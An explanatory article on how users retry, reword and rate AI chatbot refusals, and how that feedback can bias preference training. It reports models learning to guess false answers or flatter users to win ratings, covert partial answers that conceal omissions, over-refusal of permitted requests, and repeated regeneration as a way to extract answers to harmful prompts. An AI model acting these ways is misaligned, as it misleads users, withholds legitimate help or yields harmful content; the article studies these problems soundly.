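# How users respond to AI refusals by retrying and rating, and what this does to training

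## What refusals, retries and ratings are, and how they reach training

A refusal is a response in which an AI chatbot declines all or part of a request. Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a well-known bank and tells customers to confirm their passwords. The chatbot declines. The user clicks a button to get a new response to the same message, which is called a retry or regeneration. The new response still doesn't include the email, but it explains in general terms how such frauds work and how to recognise one. The user rates this response thumbs-down and closes the window.

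The exchange takes less than a minute and leaves a record of one request, two responses, a click on the regenerate button and a negative rating. The company that runs the chatbot may later train a model on that record. The record is good evidence that the user was displeased, but it is no evidence of whether the model should have written the email. The user also gave the negative rating to what was arguably the better response. The first response was a flat refusal and received no rating, while the second was partial compliance, meaning that it gave general information but withheld the details that could do harm.

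### Kinds of refusal

A model may refuse because of its developer's policy on what it should help with, or because it lacks the knowledge or ability to do what the user asks. The wording of a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", does not always make clear which reason applies.

A justified refusal is one that the developer's published policy requires. An over-refusal turns down a request that the policy allows, often because the request superficially resembles a forbidden one. Both definitions use the developer's own rules as the standard, and a user may reasonably think those rules are too strict. In that case, a user who complains about a justified refusal is objecting to the policy.

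Refusing to write the bank email is clearly justified if the developer prohibits help with fraud. A programmer who asks how to kill a stalled process on a computer and gets a short lecture about violence has received an over-refusal. A tenant who asks what the landlord said on the phone that morning gets a refusal through lack of knowledge, because the model has no way of knowing. All three users press thumbs-down. The programmer is reporting a real fault, the would-be fraudster is objecting to a safeguard that worked, and the tenant is disappointed not to get information that no model could have supplied. A model could avoid the tenant's kind of thumbs-down in future by making up the phone call.

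The rating is the same negative mark each time, so somebody has to read the request and compare the response with the policy to tell the cases apart. Some products collect slightly more information. For example, users of Google's Gemini chatbot can add a reason or a comment after they click "Bad response", according to the company's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. That step is optional, and the reason is the user's own account of what went wrong.

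### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model can respond differently to the same request. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. Two runs that differ at an early word can produce very different responses. Suppose, to simplify, that after the request for the bank email the model gives an 80% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 20% to one that leads to compliance. One run in five would then produce the email, with no change to the model, the rules or the request.

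The temperature, T, controls how often this draw picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the odds stay at 80 to 20. At 0.5, the software in effect squares the probabilities, to 0.64 and 0.04, and after rescaling the refusal has a chance of about 94%. At 2, it takes square roots, and the chance of a refusal drops to about 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen almost every time, so a retry returns much the same text.

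When a user clicks the regenerate button, the model samples another response to the same prompt. It does not review the first response, so a change from refusal to compliance does not indicate which response the policy supports.

### What users do after a refusal, and what remains

Developers distinguish explicit feedback, which is a rating the user gives on purpose, from implicit feedback, which is approval or disapproval the developer infers from the user's behaviour. Most of what a user can do after a refusal is implicit feedback.

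| What the user does | What record it leaves | Type of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates | A further response to an unchanged request | Implicit |
| Edits or rewords the request | Two versions of the request, with a response to each | Implicit |
| Switches to another model | The same request with responses from different models | Implicit |
| Presses thumbs-up, thumbs-down or a heart | A mark on one response, sometimes with a reason | Explicit |
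| Complains in the chat | An ordinary message, whose tone somebody must interpret | Implicit |
| Leaves | No further message | Implicit |

The terms are not quite settled. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learns from heart reactions, which it calls implicit signals although users give them deliberately. It also lists other signals a developer could use: whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, or whether the user returns to the chatbot the next day.

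Implicit signals take more guesswork than ratings. Someone who regenerates a refusal may object to it, or may just be curious whether the answer will change. Switching models is even more ambiguous. When GitHub (2025) let users of its Copilot coding assistant rerun a prompt with a different model, it recommended the feature for getting a faster answer, exploring alternative approaches and getting past a difficult problem. A user who switches after a refusal is probably dissatisfied, but the switch alone cannot establish that.

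Products also differ in what they keep on the screen. Gemini users can regenerate only the latest response and can move between its versions with arrows, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* adds that editing a prompt also triggers a new response. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker because it comes from replies on OpenAI's community forum. A reply in *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt* explains that an edit opens a new branch and leaves the earlier messages on the old one. Another, in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, describes a "Try again" button that replaces the previous response. Both replies concern only the display, and a response that disappears from the user's screen may well remain in the company's logs.

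### How feedback changes a model

Preference training adjusts a model to give more of the responses that people or judges prefer. Researchers call the chatbot model being adjusted the policy model. "Policy" here means the way a system chooses its actions, not the usage rules that justify a refusal.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on example responses that people or other models wrote. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's published guidelines and appeals to users.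 The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The human judgements behind such scores come as comparisons, where a person picks the better of two responses, or as ratings of single responses. Training produces far more text than people could read, so developers often fit a reward model, a separate model that learns from the collected judgements to predict how well people would rate a response. They fit it using a loss function, a formula for how far its predictions are from the actual judgements. The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy model directly on the judgements.

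A reward model tends to reproduce the habits of the people who rated its training data, so it matters a lot who they were. Developers have traditionally paid annotators to compare responses according to written guidelines. If the guidelines call for refusing to write fraudulent emails, an annotator who never wanted the email can mark the refusal as the better response. Users have no guidelines, and they press a rating button only when they choose to, for their own reasons.

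Meta's system used feedback from both annotators and users. Annotators' comparisons trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Han and colleagues trained a third, named P[Love], on the hearts that users left on responses from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversation with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way to end a chat. These conversations cover a narrow range of what people do with a chatbot, and refusals are unlikely to receive many hearts in them.

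There is still a serious case for listening to users. Han and colleagues argue that annotators work from researchers' ideas of a good response, and that real users have goals and values that those ideas leave out. Users' reactions also correlate with whether they keep using the product, which companies care about. In the Meta data, when the share of thumbs-down in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This correlation does not show that the disliked responses drove people away, but it helps explain why a company would want to train on ratings.

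Users are badly placed to judge refusals, however. A justified refusal usually denies the person who asked something they wanted and protects somebody else. The bank's customers would have received the fraudulent email, but they were not in the chat and cannot rate the refusal. Annotators can take them into account if the guidelines say so. Han and colleagues observed the effect in P[Love], which sometimes scored valid refusals low because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. This tendency, in feedback or in a reward model trained on it, is called anti-refusal bias. Annotators can also misjudge refusals, because they do not know what the user needed the answer for and may see an over-refusal as prudent.

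OpenAI also used ratings in training an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. In its account of the episode, OpenAI said the signal was often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is true of over-refusals, but a thumbs-down on a justified refusal usually means the model did what the developer intended.

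### What providers say they may do with feedback

The large providers' published terms set out what each company allows itself to do with feedback, which may be more than it does in practice. Under similar terms at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a rating can let the company use the conversation to improve its models even if the user has otherwise declined such use.

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", a setting that is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Opting out applies to new conversations. It does not fully cover sessions in OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes for sensitive cybersecurity work, and it does not cover feedback. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation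 may be used for training, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The version dated 13 March 2026 lacks the sentence about feedback, which makes the opt-out seem more complete than it does in the later version.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets out these terms and gives no separate period for rated conversations.

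Google's equivalent setting is "Keep activity". When it is off, Google does not use future chats to improve its AI models unless the user submits feedback. If the user does, for example by giving a refusal a thumbs-down, Google collects the rating along with context that can include the user's chats from the last 24 hours and any files in them, according to the privacy questions dated 26 October 2026 on the same page as its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained reviewers examine this material and could notice that the refusal was right. Google uses the material to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

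Anthropic uses chats with its Claude models for training if the user allows it in the settings. When a user rates a response, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it, according to Anthropic's undated page *Is my data used for model training?*. The five-year period took effect on 8 October 2025, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. If a user declines training, Anthropic otherwise keeps their chats for 30 days, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. The clearest statements on whether a rating overrides the opt-out come from outside the company. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, read the revised policy of August 2025 as letting Anthropic process content that users report through feedback even after they opt out.

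The default is the opposite for business customers. OpenAI does not train on their data unless the organisation opts in. In the Playground, its test page for software developers, it shows a thumbs-down button only if the organisation has enabled feedback sharing. Anthropic also excludes commercial data from training by default but makes an exception for feedback, so an employee's thumbs-down may allow it to train on the chat, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, also undated.

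Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions regenerations or reworded requests in these pages. Presumably the companies treat these retries like the rest of the conversation, adding them to the pool of possible training data only if the user permits training. But when a user rates a response, the companies keep the whole conversation. A user who has opted out of training, rewords a request four times and then presses thumbs-down may therefore hand over all four attempts along with the rating.

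## How people rate refusals compared with answers

People rate refusals well below answers, both when they choose between two responses and when they score a single response. To interpret these ratings, a developer also needs to know what the model refused and what the user would have received instead.

### Votes between a refusal and an answer

The largest set of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two language models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. The study left out longer conversations, in which a visitor might have reworded the request or tried to persuade the model to answer, so each vote concerns a first response.

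To find refusals among nearly 100,000 responses, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", which turned up about 6,700 pairs. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses from this group by hand and used the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Refusals counted as ethical if they gave safety, law or decency as the reason, and as technical if they gave the responding model's limits, such as having no access to the current price of gold. Refusals that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical. Pasch classed responses that voiced a reservation but still attempted the task as disclaimers. On labelled responses not used in training, the classifier chose the right one of five categories 88% of the time.

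| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The many ties among refusals probably include cases where both models declined the same prompt. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%.

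Some of this penalty could arise because refusals are short and voters tend to favour longer responses, or because a model that refuses often might also write worse answers in general. Pasch therefore estimated the penalty with a regression, a statistical method that holds other differences constant, in this case the two models, the length of each response and how closely it matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, so neither brevity nor the choice of model explains the gap. The first figure can exceed the ordinary win rate of 36% because the method fits a straight line to probabilities.

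The reason voters punish ethical refusals more than technical ones is less certain. Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their character, but a technical one only as a sign of the model's limits. The votes could also reflect differences in the competing answers. If a visitor asks for live prices that the model can't access, the competing answer may be an obvious guess, and some voters will prefer the honest refusal. When a model declines on ethical grounds, the competing answer is more likely to be what the visitor wanted.

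The 4% figure also leaves out the clearest cases, requests that both models declined, because it covers only prompts that at least one of the two models answered. Arena visitors are also not typical users. They come to compare models and may have no use for the answer, and some presumably type provocative prompts to see what happens. The votes are still worth taking seriously for training, because developers collect the same kind of judgement from annotators, a choice between two responses to one prompt.

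### When the alternative is a false answer

When a model doesn't know the answer, as with the tenant's question about the phone call, it can refuse or guess. Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested how people rate these options in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (September 2026). They recruited 599 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each of them 18 questions with responses from what looked like a live chatbot.

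The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles does any damage. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct and a false answer to each question in advance. One false answer claimed that American lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps their client. The researchers then divided the participants into five groups. One group saw nine correct and nine false answers, two groups saw two refusals and eight answers of each kind, and two groups saw four refusals and seven answers of each kind. In each pair of groups with the same number of refusals, one saw only a statement that the model was unable to answer, and the other also saw a short reason, either that the model had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

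Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from one to five. Correct answers averaged about 3.8, false answers about 3.0 and unexplained refusals about 1.2. Participants also rated the accuracy of the answers, giving correct ones about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1.

The scores suggest that doubts about an answer lower satisfaction much less than a refusal does. They don't show that people knowingly prefer a falsehood to no answer. False answers scored 3.1 for accuracy, near the middle of the scale, so the average participant thought them less accurate than correct answers but not wrong. Some participants surely believed them. Those who were certain an answer was false might well have rated it below a refusal, and the averages would hide this.

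Nahar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and sees two responses, a wrong city and an admission that the model is unsure. If the user prefers the wrong city because it is at least an answer, and the developer trains the model on that preference, the model learns to guess.

The experiment also tested whether occasional refusals make a system look careful, so that people trust its other answers more. They did not have this effect, and participants gave similar accuracy scores in all five groups. However, half of the answers were false in every group, so participants had no reason to score them differently. A real system that refuses when it is unsure should make fewer mistakes in the answers it does give, and users might notice this over weeks of use. The experiment cannot show whether that would increase trust, because its refusals did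 not make the other answers more accurate and the median session lasted under 17 minutes.

### Explanations, redirection and partial compliance

The wording of a refusal changes its rating, though rarely by enough to match an answer. Nahar and colleagues found that adding a short reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals. In the groups that saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be chance. People may lose patience with reasons after several refusals. They may also have tired of these particular reasons, because participants who saw four refusals read each of the two stock phrases twice. Even 1.91 was more than a point below the score for a false answer.

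*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of responses. Its 480 Prolific participants each rated eight responses, 3,840 ratings in all, to requests related to dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five responses to every request: a direct refusal of one sentence, an explained refusal that added the reason, a redirection that declined and offered related information, partial compliance that discussed the subject in general terms without usable details, and full compliance. The table gives average scores out of seven, calculated by adding the published differences to the scores for full compliance.

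| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about three and a half points, and partial compliance lowered it by less than one and a half. This suggests that developers could avoid more than half of the drop in satisfaction by having the model partially comply while withholding the details.

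Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make partial compliance sound cooperative, stay vague and never mention that it was leaving anything out. Participants still rated it about as transparent as an explained refusal, which suggests that many of them did not notice the omission. Some of the gain in ratings may therefore come from concealment. A user with a legitimate need could believe the vague answer was complete, and a rating given immediately would not reflect what they had missed.

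A chatbot can also partially comply openly, by saying that it won't write the bank email and then explaining how such frauds work. Redirection was the closest thing to this in the experiment, and it scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction than covert partial compliance. But redirection also moves to a safer topic, while partial compliance stays with the question, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to openness and how much to the change of subject.

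The Arena votes are more encouraging about stating reservations openly. Ethical disclaimers, which do this, won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, against 4% for ethical refusals. Many of the disclaimers also came with most of what the visitor had asked for, so the comparison overstates the benefit of openness. Pasch also found that longer ethical refusals did better. An increase in length of one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) went with a win rate nine points higher. The same increase in how closely a refusal matched the prompt's meaning went with a gain of 1.6 points. For technical refusals, length made no reliable difference, perhaps because a refusal such as "I have no access to live data" needs little explanation. These are correlations, and models may have written longer refusals to requests where a refusal was easier to accept.

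### Whether people allow for a harmful request

Zheng and colleagues tested whether users forgive refusals of harmful requests, as a developer would. They gave each request two possible motives. For example, a participant might ask which methods prevent network intrusions while playing either a specialist who protects a company's network or a hacker who wants to get past its defences. For some participants, the chatbot complied when the motive was benign and refused when it was malicious. For the others, it did the reverse. The chatbot's responses were written in advance, so it did not react to the motive.

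Participants preferred full compliance in both the benign and the malicious role. The published figures do not support the researchers' conclusion, drawn from one of their regressions, that people in the malicious role reacted worse to refusals than people in the benign role. The regression includes the motive, the type of response and whether the two were "aligned", meaning that a benign motive met with compliance or a malicious one with a refusal. The first two determine the third, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Adding the relevant coefficients still gives an expected score for each combination of motive and response.

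Participants rated direct refusals well below full compliance, even in a malicious role. The baseline here is the rating that participants in a benign role gave to full compliance. Direct refusals scored 3.9 points below it on satisfaction among participants in a benign role and 3.3 points below it among those in a malicious role. On ethical appropriateness, they scored 3.1 and 2.0 points below it. Participants in the malicious role were somewhat more lenient toward refusals, but they rated full compliance only 0.3 points below the baseline on both measures, so they still considered it more satisfying and more ethical than a direct refusal.

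That preference is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests were harmless as worded. Participants asked how vaccines work, what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and which documents prove someone's identity. The researchers also screened every response for harmful content, so a participant in a malicious role who received full compliance got information that any encyclopedia would supply. A chatbot that saw only the words "How do vaccines work?" and refused would be over-refusing under any ordinary policy, whatever the person intended. The experiment provides little evidence about requests that a policy clearly forbids. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether participants stayed in the role, and someone paid a small fee to pretend to be a fraudster may judge the response from their own point of view.

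People using Chatbot Arena write their own prompts. Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about violence, hate, illegal activity and similar subjects. Ethical refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while those of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Here too, voters seem to have been more lenient toward refusals of flagged prompts, but these refusals still lost about four times as often as they won.

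The moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. These included jokes, hypothetical scenarios and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably over-refusals, and the votes against them fair, although a missing flag does not prove this because the tool checks for certain kinds of content and does not apply the policy of the company whose model refused. A developer who dismissed all low ratings of refusals as bias would also ignore these fair complaints. When a refusal harms someone who needed the information, their low rating may be the only sign of it the developer gets.

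### How reward models score the same responses

Zheng and colleagues had six automatic judges score the five types of response. Five of the judges were openly available reward models that developers use in training, and the sixth was GPT-4o, instructed to score each response from −3 to 3. The requests included those written for the experiment with participants and 440 more from CASE-Bench, a test set of requests that look harmful but may be harmless in context. Each judge scored the responses to each request once with no stated motive, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers standardised the scores within each model before comparing them.

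The judge models' scores depended strongly on the user's stated motive. For harmless-sounding requests without a malicious motive, full and partial compliance tended to score highest. When the stated motive was malicious, most of the models scored direct and explained refusals highest. Partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring form of refusal under every motive. On the CASE-Bench requests, two models scored full compliance highest even when the stated motive was malicious, while others ranked it lower.

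A reward model does not have to rate refusals low just because the participants did. Meta's P[Love] showed signs of doing so, but several models in this test ranked a direct refusal first when the context called for one, presumably because they were trained on different judgements.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, because participants preferred it to the other forms of refusal. That conclusion treats the participants' ratings as the standard. But there are good grounds for preferring a clear refusal to a vague answer when the user writes "I want to break into a company's network", and for preferring a full answer when the stated motive is benign. The case for partial compliance is strongest when the motive is unknown, as it usually is for a chatbot. The nine chatbot models the researchers tested used partial compliance less than other forms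 of refusal, but they predate OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits.

### Scores for a response and opinions of the system

Users can rate a refusal poorly and still think well of the chatbot. After the 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to evaluate the whole system on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful and whether they intended to use it again. The five groups' evaluations did not differ significantly. The table compares this overall evaluation with the average satisfaction per response, both on a scale from one to five. The researchers published the satisfaction averages for the groups with no refusals and with two explained refusals. The other three were calculated from their scores for each type of response.

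| Refusals among the 18 responses | Average satisfaction per response | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.21 | 3.32 |
| Two, without a reason | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| Four, with a reason | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Four, without a reason | 2.91 | 3.21 |

Averaging the ratings of single responses makes the system with four unexplained refusals look almost half a point worse than the system that never refuses, but its overall evaluation was only 0.14 points lower. The two columns come from different questions, so their points are not exactly equivalent, but ratings of single responses can clearly overstate how much refusals lower the overall evaluation. They also favour the system that never refuses, even though it gave nine false answers and the system with four refusals gave seven.

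Nahar and colleagues estimate that the system without refusals scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with refusals making no difference to ratings and with refusals lowering them by about a quarter of a point. Participants also had no stake in the answers. Someone who needs a chatbot for work and is refused every day may form a harsher opinion than someone who saw four refusals about chewing gum and bitcoin.

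Participants who scored high on need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers combined with discomfort at uncertainty, did prefer the system that never refused. They rated it 0.41 points above the systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. The gap between their accuracy scores for correct and false answers was 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people who scored low on the trait. If a developer adjusted a chatbot to please these users, it would give more guesses to the people least likely to catch the mistakes.

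None of these studies measured thumbs-down clicks. Nahar's and Zheng's participants had to rate every response, and people go to the Arena to vote, whereas users of an ordinary chatbot seldom rate anything. Furious users click, but someone who would give a refusal two out of five in an experiment may close the window without rating it. The studies make it very likely that refusals attract more than their share of negative clicks, but they don't estimate how many there are or how often they fall on justified refusals.

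### What refusals do to competition between providers

Users who dislike a refusal can also take the request to another company's model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this possibility using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used a discrete choice model, which economists use to infer how much each feature of a product matters to people from the choices they make. Their model covers both whether a user writes a safe or a risky prompt and which language model's response the user prefers, taking refusals into account.

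Invented numbers show how such a model works. In a common version, each option has a score for its appeal, and the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* (about 2.72) raised to the difference in scores. Suppose a strict provider's answers score one point higher than a lenient rival's. Users then choose the strict provider about 73% of the time. If a refusal lowers the score by three points, the strict provider falls two points behind on the risky prompts it refuses, and users choose it only 12% of the time on those prompts. If a regulator then requires both providers to refuse those prompts, both lose three points, so the strict provider regains its one-point lead and users again choose it about 73% of the time.

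The economists Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary language models give better responses and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but also refuse more. Their refusals allow weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. Kireyev and Vitorino present this as a trade-off between safety and competition, and their framework identifies the policies that do best on one for a given level of the other.

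The analysis implies that a company with a strict policy loses users mainly among people who send risky prompts. It is harder to tell from these votes how much that matters to the business, because Arena visitors do not pay for a subscription and the site chooses which two models they compare. An office worker whose employer has bought one chatbot for the whole company cannot easily switch, and may retry the same chatbot after a refusal.

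## Regenerating and rewording after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can send the same chatbot the same request again or reword it. The log looks similar either way, with a refusal followed by an answer. When the wording is identical, the different outcome comes from chance, and if the policy calls for one outcome, either the refusal or the answer was a mistake. When the wording has changed, the model may be responding to something new, and both responses can be right if the user added relevant information.

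### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model answers a certain request with probability p each time and otherwise refuses it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n end in a refusal is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the model refuses 98% of the time, a user who keeps regenerating the response has an 18% chance of getting an answer within 10 attempts and a 64% chance within 50.

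This calculation applies to a single request. Developers often test a model by sending it many different requests once each, and a 2% answer rate on such a test can arise in several ways. The model may have a 2% chance of answering each request, or it may always answer the same 2% of requests and never answer the rest, in which case retrying changes nothing. The table shows the share of requests that get at least one answer in three invented cases with the same average answer rate.

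| How the 2% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers every request 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| It answers one request in ten 20% of the time, and the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| It answers one request in fifty every time, and the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If p is a request's chance of being answered on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one answer in n attempts is one minus the average of (1 − p)^n across the requests. For a given average p, retrying helps less the more p varies between requests. In the middle row, each refusal makes it more likely that the request is one the model never answers, so the chance of an answer falls from 2% on the first attempt to about 0.2% on the eleventh, after ten refusals.

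A developer who wants to know whether a model will keep refusing a request has to send it many times. Ten refusals in ten attempts are weak evidence, because a model that answers the request 26% of the time would still refuse all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty. Ruling out an answer rate above 1% by the same standard takes about 300 refusals in a row.

The attempts may also not be independent. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports avoiding the regenerate button because, in the researchers' view, ChatGPT tends to make its new response different from the first. The paper gives no measurements of this, and the product has changed since. If a regenerate button does work this way, tests that send each request in a fresh chat will underestimate how often a retry changes the outcome.

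### How often the same request gets a different decision

The most detailed measurements come from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven openly available models on 2,650 prompts from three public test sets. About half called for a refusal and the rest for an answer. Each model first responded by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The researchers kept the prompts that the model refused, between 1,107 and 1,313 depending on the model, and drew ten random samples for each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models labelled every response as a refusal or not by majority vote, and the researchers did not count incoherent text as an answer.

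The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published rates for each test set. The first is the share of all samples that were not refusals, including a few incoherent ones. The second applies the formula above, assuming every prompt had that same chance of an answer. The last two columns are the shares of prompts that the model actually answered at least once in ten samples.

| Model | Samples without a refusal, temperature 1.0 | Expected share of prompts answered if chances were equal | Measured share, temperature 1.0 | Measured share, temperature 2.0 |
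|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5% | 43% | 17% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.6% | 31% | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.0% | 40% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.9% | 26% | 11% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.5% | 43% | 17% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.3% | 21% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 12% | 3% | 16% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the measured shares are well under half of what they would be if every prompt had the same chance of being answered. The answers came from a small group of prompts that the models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. When a model answered a prompt at least once, it did so in roughly three or four of the ten samples on average. Someone who keeps regenerating a refusal from one of these models will therefore tend to get an answer within a few tries or not get one within ten.

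According to the test sets' labels, 8% to 17% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, should have been answered. Based on the published figures for Qwen2.5 7B, about 4% of its samples for the harmful prompts at a temperature of 1.0 were not refusals, compared with nearly a fifth for the harmless ones. For this model at least, a retry was much more likely to overturn an over-refusal than a justified refusal.

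That gives a developer some evidence about the kind of refusal behind a changed response, but the strength of the evidence depends on what people ask. Among the prompts Qwen2.5 refused, harmful ones outnumbered harmless ones by more than eleven to one, so most of the changed responses still concerned harmful requests. An ordinary chatbot receives a far larger share of harmless requests, so most of its changed responses could easily concern harmless ones.

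Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) on 876 prompts, all harmful. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge model labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts drew responses with more than one label.

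Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, which may not matter if the partial response withholds the dangerous details. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 25% to 11%. The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful.

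As expected, labels varied more at a higher temperature. Among the five responses at a temperature of 1.0, labels differed for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. They also differed for 5% to 12% of prompts at a temperature of 0, where they should not have differed at all. One likely reason is that graphics processors can round numbers differently when they handle many requests at once, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text all five times for 73% of prompts, while Qwen2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

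The judge also made mistakes. For Qwen2.5, 154 prompts produced five identical responses at a temperature of 0, but the judge gave those identical responses different labels in nine cases. Under the repeated-attempt formula, even a judge that randomly mislabels only one response in a hundred would make 18% of perfectly stable prompts seem to change over 20 samples. To check the effect of labelling errors, Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed. Across the two models that both judges had labelled, the share of changing prompts fell from 27% to 18%. The true share could be higher or lower than 18%, since the check may remove real borderline responses and keep errors that both judges share.

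Larsen also warns that a person could exploit the instability by asking repeatedly, and estimates that the median number of attempts needed is two. This figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model in which the model complied at least once. A model that complies with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so two attempts corresponds to complying about half the time. The estimate therefore describes requests that the models answered readily, and is a poor guide to requests they nearly always refused.

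For testing, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, one sample matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time, three samples 95% and ten samples 98%. This is a sensible way to find a model's usual decision, but it will not find rare answers. If a model answers a request once in twenty attempts, the majority of three samples will almost always be a refusal, but a user who keeps retrying will eventually get an answer.

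All of these models are much smaller than the ones behind the major chatbots, and Howard and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial products. The uneven spread between requests probably will, since some requests are harder than others for any model to classify.

### Making a refusal hold

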